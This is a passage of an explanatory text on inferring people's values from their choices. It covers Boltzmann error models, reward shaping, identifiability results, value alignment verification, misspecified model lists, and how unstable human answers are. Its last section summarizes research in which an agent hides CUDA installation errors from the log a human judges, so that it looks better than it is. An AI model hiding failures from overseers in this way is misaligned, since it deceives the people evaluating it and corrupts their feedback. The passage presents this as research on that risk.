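The Boltzmann formula is one of them. If β is positive, people choose better options more often than worse ones, which excludes the client who plans as badly as possible. But the formula misleads when someone makes the same mistake every day, like the father with the slow watch. Some researchers have therefore modelled specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This can help with the client's walks if the bias also shows up elsewhere. A client who misjudges distances will probably arrive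 late at the doctor's too, while one who likes the view will leave home in time.

A bias can reveal values that rational behavior would not. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a hole that someone might fall into on the way. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about the preference. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, which reveals the preference, but only to an observer who knows that the person is optimistic.

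Psychologists can't supply this knowledge without making assumptions, because classifying a choice as a mistake already assumes something about what the participant wanted. Some researchers hope to avoid this by treating biases as the best use of a limited brain in the environment where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach would be extremely difficult to carry out and wrongly assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

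Asking the client what they want can't separate these models on its own, because an answer is behaviour too. A client who does everything backwards would also say the opposite of what they want. The answer is useful only if the assistant assumes that people usually try to describe their values correctly. This assumption is reasonable, but the answers alone can't establish it.

Looking inside the person could provide more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have inferred from his confidence that he will probably win. She calls in either case, but if Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner,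 and whether she called because they were good or because they were bad. The observer would still have to assume that a variable called "chance of winning" means what its name suggests. With a human Alice, the observer would have to work out what her brain activity represents.

### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) starts from a different problem: people care about far more than they ever get to show. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run from one. He is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does too, because a scorpion threatens other things the cousin surely values, such as health.

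He argues that values have a rational structure in which people want many things for the sake of others. He expresses this with the formula

value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the sum of the differences it makes to other outcomes

Each difference is the expected value of the other outcome if the first one occurs, minus its expected value if the first doesn't. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0, and believes a vaccine would lower her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her. An observer who sees her get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, but an agent that fits a plain reward function may conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated.

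This is a good way to avoid tests, especially dangerous ones. The home-care assistant doesn't need a trial to find out that its client would hate to fall down the stairs. But the method needs some known values to start from, and de Font-Reaulx accepts that behaviour doesn't determine them. He imagines Ben taking a tin of anchovies off a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may think the tin contains tuna. An observer decides between these explanations using prior information, for example that Ben hates anchovies.

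The rational structure also can't be used to tell whether all the starting values are reversed. If the flu were worth 100 to Miriam, the formula would make the vaccine worth −6, and her values would fit together just as well. Someone with those values who always acted against them would get vaccinated too. So de Font-Reaulx's reply solves much of the problem of untested values, but it relies on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an agent needs.

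### Changes to a reward function that don't affect behaviour

Even if the assistant knew that its client planned perfectly, many reward functions would predict the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes none of a perfect planner's choices. A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. Someone assigns each situation a number, called its potential, and changes the reward for each step from one situation to the next:

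new reward = old reward + γ × potential of the next situation − potential of the current situation

The discount γ says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the potential of the final situation is zero. Suppose γ is 0.9, the river has a potential of −10 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The rewards for the client's walk become:

| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
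| Home to river | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −5 |
| River to shop | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10 |
| Whole river route | 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4 | −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4 |
| Whole road route | 1 | 1 |

The client enjoys walking to the river under the old rewards, but under the new ones dislikes walking there and is delighted to leave. Both sets of rewards put the river route ahead by 3, so they also predict the same choices from a client who errs according to the Boltzmann formula. The potentials cancel out in the same way for any layout of the paths.

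*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that an expert's behaviour determines the reward function only up to such a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also does not determine the rewards in cases the expert never encounters. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from sequences of choices. Researchers in both fields can choose one reward function by adding a convention. Here, a rule that the last leg of any walk has zero reward would select the old rewards, but nothing in the client's behaviour supports that rule over another.

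### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an agent could still not know after collecting unlimited data of one kind in one environment. Some of their main results are:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who never errs | any change that keeps the same actions best, and most rewards in situations the person never visits |
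| Demonstrations with Boltzmann errors | shaping, how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results, and steps nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of whole courses of events, with Boltzmann errors | shaping that gives all starting points the same potential, and steps nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of pieces of any length, with Boltzmann errors | impossible steps only |
| Comparisons of pieces, without errors | scale, impossible steps and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order of the rewards |
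| Choices between gambles over whole courses of events | scale, the same shaping as for comparisons of whole courses, and steps nobody can reach |

Comparing pieces of the route separates the two versions of the client's walk. The assistant can ask whether the client would rather walk to the river, with nothing afterwards, or not walk at all. The old reward for that piece is 4 and the new one is −5, so they predict opposite answers. This works only if the client judges the piece by itself, because a client who imagines going on to the shop is judging the whole route again.

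A client's comparisons reveal more when the client sometimes errs. If the assistant knows that β is 0.5 and the client chooses one option 82% of the time, the difference in reward between the two options must be about 3. A client who never errs would choose the better option every time, whether the difference was 3 or 300. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data, and a home-care client won't answer the same question hundreds of times.

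Unlike a ranking, gambles can show how much more the client values one option than another, and they don't rely on errors to do so. Suppose the client likes a day full of help best, a day with some help second and a day without help least. If the client is indifferent between the middle day and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best day and a 30% chance of the worst, the middle day's value is 70% of the way from the worst day's to the best day's.

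### When the remaining ambiguity matters

An agent doesn't have to separate models that all recommend the same action, which is why EC² groups hypotheses by decision. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity of most data sources is harmless if the agent only needs the best plan for the environment the data came from. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps example in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16% to 24%. Other reward functions might have fitted the trips equally well, but the choice between them doesn't matter if they rank the routes the same way.

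Rankings without errors are an exception, because an agent may have to compare a guaranteed result with a gamble. If a client has ranked three days, and one plan leads to the middle day while another has an even chance of the best or the worst, the ranking doesn't show which plan is better.

Ambiguity is more dangerous when the agent's environment changes. Suppose the client meets a friend on half of the river walks. In one model, a river walk is worth 8 with the friend and 0 without. In another, it is worth 4 either way. The river route is worth 4 on average in both models, and the road is worth 1. If the friend moves away and visits only one day in ten, the river route is worth 0.8 in the first model and still 4 in the second, so the road is now the better route in the first model but not in the second.

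The two models could differ by much more. A model in which a walk is worth 54 with the friend and −46 without also fits the old behaviour, but it makes the river route worth −36 after the move. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities of an action's results have changed, then for any expected reward, some reward function fits all the old demonstrations and gives the action that expected reward. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's result, as they do here.

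The same change is also a test, because the client's first few walks after the move will help to separate the models. The assistant can get this information sooner by asking whether the client would prefer a walk with the friend or one without. Shaping leaves the preferred choice the same after this kind of change, but not after a change in where the walk ends. If a taxi picks the client up at the river and nothing afterwards counts, the river scores 4 under the old rewards and −5 under the new ones, while the road scores 1 under both, so the preference switches from the river to the road.

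Economists often have to make predictions about situations they have no data on. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been very high and hardly varied. The researchers estimated what car owners wanted under the high tax and simulated what they would do under lower taxes. Data from before a tax cut can't fully test such a prediction, so it depends partly on the researchers' assumptions.

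New environments are less useful when the agent doesn't know how the person plans, because a different planner can explain each new observation. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the agent is for. An assistant that puts the client's walking shoes by the door doesn't need to know why the client takes the river path, but one that drives the client to the shop does, because it has to choose between the view and the shorter journey. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), removing all the ambiguity will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

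### Checking a machine's values with two queries

Checking whether a machine's values match a known reward function is easier than discovering them. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), by Brown, Schneider and colleagues, a machine passes if, from any starting state, it would earn a total reward within a small amount ε of the best possible. Brown and colleagues prove that two queries are enough to establish this for every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the available actions and their results differ.

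Suppose the manufacturer of the home-care assistant wants to test it before delivery. The manufacturer rescales its own reward function so that the best state is worth 1 (the client gets exactly the help they want) and the worst is worth 0 (the family reads the client's records). A state in which the client manages alone is worth 0.6. The test then works as follows:

1. The tester calculates a margin, ε × (1 − γ) ÷ 2. With an ε of 1 and a γ of 0.9, it is 0.05.
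2. The tester builds an artificial environment where the machine can either stay in its current state forever or accept a gamble that sends it to the best or the worst state for good. In each state, the probability of the best state is slightly below what that state is worth. For the client who manages alone, it is 0.55. The machine should always stay.
3. The tester builds a second environment where the probability is slightly above what each state is worth, or 0.65 in the example. The machine should always gamble.
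4. If the machine does both, its own rescaled value for each state is within 0.05 of the manufacturer's. An error of 0.05 per step adds up to at most 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The machine may overrate its own plan by that much and underrate the best plan by that much, so it loses at most 1 in total.

The figure of two queries is a little misleading, because each query reveals the machine's choice in every state. With 1,000 states, the test covers nearly 2,000 choices. Learning an unknown reward function this way would take more queries, and the number would grow with the logarithm of the number of states. The margin also shrinks as γ approaches 1, so the tester has to calculate it for the highest γ the machine will use. The proof doesn't cover a machine that values all states equally, which could pass by luck because it considers every choice equally good.

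The theorem assumes the machine is rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best by its own reward function. The tester can then infer its values from its choices and predict what it will do elsewhere. Brown and colleagues show that without any such assumption, no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment. For example, a machine that picks one of two actions at random still has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving 20 right answers in a row.

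The same test is a poor way for the assistant to check whether its favourite value model fits its client, because it consists entirely of near-ties, where people make most of their mistakes. Suppose the model is exactly right and the client errs according to the Boltzmann formula, with a β of 10 on the scale from 0 to 1. When the margin is 0.05, the client gives the expected answer only 62% of the time. If the test covers ten states, the client would give all 20 expected answers about once in 13,000 attempts.

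A client who distorts probabilities, as in prospect theory, might also refuse the gamble at 0.65 even though the model describes their values correctly. The assistant could only describe these gambles, because carrying one out would have a 35% chance of leaving the client in the worst state permanently.

Brown and colleagues also tested less demanding methods, in which a machine compares pairs of routes. In a small grid world with an island, two comparisons were enough to verify any rational robot whose reward depended on the same features. In a driving simulator, they built tests from the preferences of a simulated person, and one six-question test classified every reward function correctly. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

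A wider margin would make the gambles easier for a person to judge. With a margin of 0.3, the client in the example would give the expected answer 95% of the time. But the assistant would learn only that managing alone is worth between 0.3 and 0.9.

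## What happens when every model on the list is wrong?

The home-care assistant has so far looked for the right model among Comfort, Independence and Privacy. Suppose its client in fact wants, above all, not to be a burden. The client believes that the family pays for the assistant by the hour, so they turn down help and don't complain when there is none. They prefer to leave the sensors on, because a quick alarm after a fall would spare everyone trouble. The assistant runs three tests and looks up how probable each answer was under its models:

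| Test and answer | Comfort | Independence | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the day of doing everything alone | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Doesn't complain during the day without help | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Picks the day with the sensors on | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the model after all three | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The assistant is now 95% sure of a false model. It will leave the client to carry the laundry upstairs, although the client would gladly hand it over if that inconvenienced nobody. Statisticians call this misspecification, which here means that no value model or choice model on the agent's list is true.

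### Confidence in the least bad model

An agent that uses Bayes' rule compares its models only with one another, and their probabilities always add to one. A model can therefore gain probability just because its rivals do worse. Suppose two models start equally probable. One predicts that a client will accept 80% of offers of help, and the other predicts 20%. If the client accepts 60 offers out of 100, the odds in favour of the first model are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. Yet 60 acceptances are five standard deviations below the 80 that the first model predicts.

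More data of the same kind only makes the agent more confident in a wrong model. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) cites a standard result that goes back to Berk (1966). If the data are representative, the agent's predictions approach those of the model on its list whose predictions diverge least from the truth on average.

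The false model that fits best on average may be good enough for an agent that has no better model. But which model fits best depends on the cases in the average, and an agent that chooses its own tests also chooses those cases.

### Tests that hide the mistake

Suppose the assistant assumes that each extra hour of help changes the client's satisfaction by the same amount, so a graph of satisfaction against hours would be a straight line. In fact, satisfaction equals hours × (10 − hours). It is 0 with no help, rises to 25 with five hours and falls back to 0 with ten. The most informative places to test a straight line's slope are its ends, where a small change in slope makes the largest difference, so the assistant tries only days with no help and days with ten hours. It finds a satisfaction of 0 on both and concludes that help makes no difference.

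This line fits every test perfectly, but its average squared error over the whole range from zero to ten hours is 333. If the assistant had picked the hours at random, its line would still have been nearly flat, but at a height of about 17, with an average squared error of about 56. The assistant would also have seen from the random days that a straight line doesn't fit.

Active learning bias is the extra error that remains because an agent learned from tests it chose instead of from representative cases. Sloman and colleagues measured it in 1,000 simulations of 100 tests each, where the truth was a quadratic curve and each input was a number from 0 to 100. They scored the learner by how much probability it gave to new observations drawn evenly from the whole range. When the learner considered quadratic or cubic curves, the truth was on its list, and choosing tests by information gain reduced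 the error faster than picking them at random, though both methods ended up equally accurate. When the learner considered only straight lines, the chosen tests led to worse predictions than the random ones.

The bias was larger when the truth was further from any straight line. In this kind of regression, the responses don't affect which test is most informative, so the learner chooses the same unrepresentative tests however wrong it is. Those tests cause more bias when the model is further from the truth. Sloman and colleagues had expected the larger bias for a different reason. They thought a more mistaken learner would choose worse tests.

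The bias disappeared when the learner assumed noisier observations. The researchers raised the assumed standard deviation of the noise from 100 to 1,000, although the real one was still 100, and chosen tests then did about as well as random ones. The change also affected which tests the learner chose, so the researchers repeated the simulations with the original tests and found nearly the same improvement. The benefit therefore came from less confident predictions. With an assumed standard deviation of 100, a prediction that is off by 300 incurs a penalty of 4.5 for the miss. With 1,000, that penalty falls to 0.045, but every prediction incurs a further 2.3, even if it is exactly right. The learner avoids large penalties, but it learns less from each test and still believes the relationship is a straight line.

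### The wrong theory of risky choice

Sloman and colleagues then turned to gambles, which other researchers had already used to choose between theories of risky choice. They generated 200 gambles at random, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and simulated people who could accept a gamble or keep what they had. The learner assumed a simple form of expected utility theory:

value of a gamble = p × gain^α − (1 − p) × loss^α

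Here p is the probability of the gain, and the learner has to find α, which is between 0 and 1. When the simulated people followed this formula, chosen and random gambles eventually led to equally good predictions, but chosen gambles did so faster.

In other simulations, the people followed cumulative prospect theory, which distorts probabilities and gives losses extra weight. For example, a gamble might offer an even chance of winning 10 dollars or losing 8. In the learner's formula, the gain outweighs the loss for every α above zero, so the learner always predicts that people will accept at least half the time. But if losses count 1.8 times as much as gains, a simulated person might accept only about 30% of the time, which no value of α can reproduce.

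With these people, the learner that chose gambles by information gain predicted choices across the 200 gambles systematically worse than the learner that chose them at random. The bias again tended to grow with the distance between the theories, though less regularly than in the regression. Assuming that people choose more erratically than they do reduced the harm here too. In a third set of simulations, which used yes-or-no responses to a curve, the same assumption reduced the bias but did not remove it.

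This is a reason for an agent that learns values to set β, the assumed rationality of the person, lower than the person's observed consistency alone would suggest. Setting β too high is dangerous. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports that methods that use chosen questions to rule out reward functions are highly vulnerable to false answers unless their designers build in some protection.

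### What later work confirms and corrects

Moral judgements are a likely place for this problem, because psychologists don't agree on how people make them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The learner assumed that each feature of a patient, such as age or number of dependents, adds a fixed amount to the patient's score. The simulated people broke this assumption in one of three ways:

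- They used if-then rules, such as giving priority to patients over 50 whatever their exact age.
- They let features interact, for example by giving dependents more weight if the patient was young.
- They used features that the learner could not see.

Small departures from the assumed model did little harm, and chosen questions still beat random ones after 30 comparisons. As the number of interactions or missing features grew, accuracy fell and the advantage of choosing questions shrank. With if-then rules and few features, chosen questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse. Keswani and colleagues therefore confirm that misspecification makes chosen questions less effective, although in their simulations it more often removed the advantage than reversed it.

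Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, correct part of the 2022 explanation. They split the squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = (best model − truth)² + (learned model − best model)² + 2 × (best model − truth) × (learned model − best model)

Suppose the truth is 6 and the best model on the list predicts 4. A learned model that predicts 3 has a squared error of 9, while one that predicts 5 has a squared error of 1, although both are equally far from the best model. The second has a smaller error because its difference from the best model partly cancels the best model's own error. On average over all cases, a learned model can't beat the best one on the list, but tests can steer it towards differences that offset the best model's errors where the list is most wrong.

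Tang and colleagues' method, R-IDeA, multiplies a test's information gain by two other factors. One favours tests that make the whole collection of tests more like the cases the model will face. The other favours tests on which the current model disagrees with a second model, which is trained to fit the same responses but make different predictions. In simulations of fitting a curve, locating sources of sound and timing blood samples after a dose of a drug, models fitted to R-IDeA's tests predicted better than those fitted to random tests or to tests chosen by information gain alone. In the sound and drug simulations, R-IDeA also chose the least representative tests of any method. Unrepresentative tests therefore don't always make predictions worse, and making tests representative doesn't fully solve the problem. Users must also tune the method's settings, and Tang and colleagues don't yet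 have a principled way to do that.

Another line of work changes how an agent learns from responses. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, point out that the agent uses its model twice, to choose the test and to interpret the response, so a false model can do damage both times. They replace Bayes' rule with

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−ω × loss)

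where the loss measures how badly a model fits the response. Bayes' rule is the special case in which ω is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the response's probability. With the same loss and an ω of 0.5, the daughter who saw her father board the later bus would have lowered the probability of her model from 0.70 to 0.52 instead of 0.34.

The version that Barlas and colleagues mainly study also gives less weight to responses far from what the model predicts. In one example, a program had to find two hidden objects from signal measurements, some of which were corrupted. The standard method failed to find both, and the new one succeeded. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls it ad hoc to put this kind of update into the information gain formula. It proposes choosing the test with the best worst-case result, which extends the pessimism of the earlier rules about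 cost to errors in the model itself.

Barlas and colleagues deal with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. A value missing from every model is a different problem, because surprising answers may be the only evidence of it. If the home-care client is delighted to accept help, an assistant that gives less weight to surprising answers will learn less from the answer that matters most.

### A robot that notices when it doesn't understand

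*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates β in the Boltzmann formula together with the person's values. Most robots that learn from people assume a fixed β. If some list of weights explains the person's movements well, the robot infers a high β for that list. If the movements look erratic under every list, β is low for all of them, and the robot infers that the person may care about something its model leaves out. The weights in every list must have the same overall magnitude, because doubling them has the same effect as doubling β.

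Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. The robot compared 19 sets of weights for these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the three features, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights.

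The method failed when the person started from a different position, although the arm's path began and ended in the same places as before. Some people who kept the cup away from themselves now also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. The home-care assistant became confident in Independence in the same way. Other people's demonstrations passed close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell again when it used all 12 together.

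The reverse error also occurred. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup near the table, most lowered it gradually, but according to the robot's formula they should have lowered it at once. Single demonstrations therefore looked erratic even though the right feature was on the list, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify that feature clearly.

For corrections during a task, the robot needs a faster method. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and estimates

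β = k ÷ (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, λ is the weight people put on saving effort, and effort is the squared size of the push. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so the difference is small and β is high. Someone who twists the cup upright also moves it a little nearer the table, but that would be a very inefficient way to lower it, so β is low. The robot then learns less from the push.

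In a user study, another 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks. In the two tasks where the feature they had to correct was missing from the robot's list, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two did about equally well. People also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, but they did not feel that it understood them better or completed the task better. Bobu and colleagues designed it to avoid learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it had no way to learn the missing feature.

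We can't tell from a low β whether the list of values or the choice model is wrong. A long, flexible list makes errors even harder to detect, because one of its models can usually explain any single answer. Bobu and colleagues conclude that with such a list, the robot needs much more data, and more varied data.

### How the assistant could find the missing value

The home-care assistant could start by comparing the client's answers with the predictions of its favourite model. This would reveal no problem after the first three tests, because Independence gave each answer a probability of at least 0.8. Further tests chosen by information gain may not help, because none of the three models includes who pays, so the assistant has no reason to vary who pays in its offers of help.

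Sloman and colleagues suggest including some exploratory trials. The assistant could reserve a share of its questions for harmless situations picked at random from ordinary life. Suppose it makes ten offers of help, and the client refuses the five that would cost the family extra and accepts the five that would use hours they have already paid for.

A count of the answers would be only mildly suspicious. Independence predicts two acceptances in ten, and five or more would occur about 3% of the time. Privacy predicts exactly five. The pattern becomes clear only when the assistant sorts the offers by cost to the family. Under Independence, the probability of five acceptances out of five in one group is 1 in 3,125. But an assistant that sorts its records in hundreds of ways will find some striking patterns by chance, so it should check this one with new offers.

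It could also reserve some probability for "none of these", say 0.05, and reduce the other priors in proportion. This entry has to make predictions too, or Bayes' rule can't update it. One option is to let it learn each kind of answer from scratch. It gives a first "yes" a probability of 1/2, a second in a row 2/3, a third 3/4 and so on, so five identical answers have a probability of 1/6. The first three tests lower its probability from 0.05 to 0.03. After the ten offers, the probabilities are:

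| | Three models only | With "none of these", offers sorted by cost | With "none of these", offers not sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.02 | less than 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Independence | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Privacy | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| None of these | – | 0.88 | 0.09 |

Without the extra entry, the assistant still mostly believes in the Independence model. Adding the entry lets it recognise that something is missing, but only if it tracks what each offer costs the family. Merker and colleagues' robot, which asks about features that people neglected to teach, has a similar limit because it needs a starting list of candidate features.

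Once "none of these" is the most probable entry, the assistant needs new models. It could ask the client why they turned down an offer, or it could have a person or language model suggest explanations for the pattern. Sloman and colleagues recommend alternating between flexible models, which can reveal an unexpected shape in the data, and simpler ones that researchers revise to match that shape.

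Two new models would fit the ten offers. The client may want not to be a burden, or may only dislike seeing the family spend money. Since the assistant wrote both models to explain those answers, the same answers can't count as a test of them. It could instead ask whether the client would accept a free lift from a neighbour who is driving to the shop anyway, and from one who would have to make a special trip:

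| Model | Neighbour is going anyway | Neighbour makes a special trip |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | refuses | refuses |
| Dislikes the family's spending | accepts | accepts |
| Doesn't want to be a burden | accepts | refuses |

The assistant should keep some probability on "none of these" even if the client accepts the first lift and refuses the second, because a client who enjoys the neighbour's company but hates feeling indebted would make the same choices.

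## How far can people's answers be trusted?

The client who doesn't want to be a burden answered every question honestly, but the assistant still reached the wrong conclusion because its list of models was incomplete. Even with a complete list, honest answers can mislead the assistant. The client may overlook the difference that matters, answer differently next week, not know what happened, or approve of something they would reject after thinking it over. Hypothetical bias, which arises when nothing is at stake, is a further source of error.

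### Answers given without much attention

Under the Boltzmann formula, a choice is hard when the options are almost equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that it can also be hard because a large difference is difficult to see, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle mistake. Xing's model of the respondent is

log-odds of choosing an option = default + attention × difference in value

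The difference in value is the difference the person would find after considering everything relevant. Attention is close to zero when the person can hardly detect that difference. The default is a tendency to choose an option regardless of its value, perhaps because it comes first or looks familiar.

Suppose the home-care client picks one of two care plans 60% of the time, which means log-odds of about 0.4 (the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4). If there is no default, the plans could differ in value to the client by 0.4 with an attention of 1, or by 4 with an attention of 0.1. Asking the same question a thousand times would measure the 60% more precisely, but it wouldn't show which of these explanations is right.

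Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In a home-care version of Xing's example, plan A is the best of three because it deletes the sensor records every night, but this is in the small print. Plan B is better than plan C because it includes a cooked dinner, which is on the first line:

| Plans compared | Difference in value | Attention | How often the client picks the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
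| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The client favours the better plan in every pair. But if the assistant fits one score per plan with the Boltzmann formula, it gets about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so it recommends B. B's score is too high because the client prefers it to C so strongly. The assistant could detect the error, because log-odds based on scores have to add up. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so they should be 2.4 for A over C, but the actual figure is only 0.4.

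Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. No set of scores could account for about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only chance errors (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and it may not be due to inattention, because the votes came from different people asking about different things.

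An agent can't make up for a person's inattention by choosing its questions cleverly. To find out which of two options is better with at most a 5% chance of error, it needs at least 21 answers if the person's attention multiplied by the difference between the options is 0.4, and at least about 2,000 if that product is 0.04. Xing proves a related limit for agents that choose each question based on earlier answers.

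An agent that ignores attention will also pick the wrong questions. Suppose two equally probable value models rank two plans in opposite orders, with a difference in value of 4 under each model. An agent that assumes an attention of 1 expects the answer to provide 0.87 bits of information. If attention is really 0.1, the answer provides only 0.03 bits. The assistant would do better to move the line about the records to the top of the page before asking.

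### The same question on another day

People who pay attention may still change their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were least consistent when many features favored opposite choices. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same case will differ about 32% of the time.

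Other studies also found that people change their answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two earlier experiments with kidney cases, one with 30 people and one with 82. Keswani and colleagues put the variation in that work at 10% to 18% for some cases. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people rated six dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, then rated them again about a week later. On average, 49% changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14% moved to the other side of the seven-point scale. The researchers compared these results with studies of other moral judgements and found that ratings of such dilemmas were not unusually unstable.

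People change their judgements about a language model's answers too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people compared pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 59% of the comparisons where they had at first found one answer only slightly better, and in 74% of the rest.

An agent can estimate how reliable people's answers are by repeating questions, without knowing which answers are correct. If a person chooses their usual favourite with probability r, they give the same answer twice with probability r² + (1 − r)². Agreement of 68% therefore implies an r of about 0.8, and 59% implies about 0.71. These figures assume that every comparison is equally hard, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

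How much the instability matters to an agent depends on its form. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues simulated people who changed their priorities partway through a series of up to 50 comparisons. Some simplified their priorities, for example by keeping only the most important feature, while others switched to an unrelated set. With five features, an agent using information gain recovered well and soon did better than one that asked at random. With ten features and a late change, it often did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse, because it had chosen its earlier questions to refine an estimate of priorities the person no longer held.

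They also compared two kinds of random variation. When the simulated people had fixed priorities but sometimes misjudged the total, mostly in close cases, choosing questions by information gain still beat choosing them at random. When the priorities themselves varied from one question to the next, it had almost no advantage. The Boltzmann formula describes the first kind of variation, so an agent that relies on it may overestimate how much it will learn from the questions it chooses.

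An agent that knows people take time to settle can discard their first answers or give more weight to recent ones. But it also needs to tell a change of mind from noise. Suppose the assistant asks the client every week whether to leave the sensors on, and the client gives an unintended answer 20% of the time. If the client says "yes" for four weeks and then "no" for four weeks, the evidence favours a single change of mind over a constant preference for "yes" by about 61 to 1, assuming the change was equally likely to fall between any two consecutive weeks. If the answers alternate between "yes" and "no" over the eight weeks, the evidence favours a change by less than 3 to 1.

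Even strong evidence of a change doesn't settle which answer the assistant should follow. The client may have thought more carefully about privacy or grown tired of the question. In the 2025 kidney study, some people seemed to use fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear direction. Keswani and colleagues argue that an agent should follow a considered change and ignore one caused by fatigue, but choices alone don't show which kind of change has happened.

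People may answer a question even when they have no preference about it, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. The paper distinguishes answers given without a preference from preferences that people construct on the spot. A constructed preference still reflects something the person cares about, but it may depend on the wording. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate.

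### When the person sees only part of what happened

A client who reads a daily summary judges the summary, which may leave things out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what an agent learns from such judgements. In one example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a program that needs them. The person judging the agent sees only a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it.

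The drivers are worth 1. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried and that it failed and hid the error. A silent log therefore looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure. On average, the agent's options compare as follows:

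| After installing the drivers | Real value | Value as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

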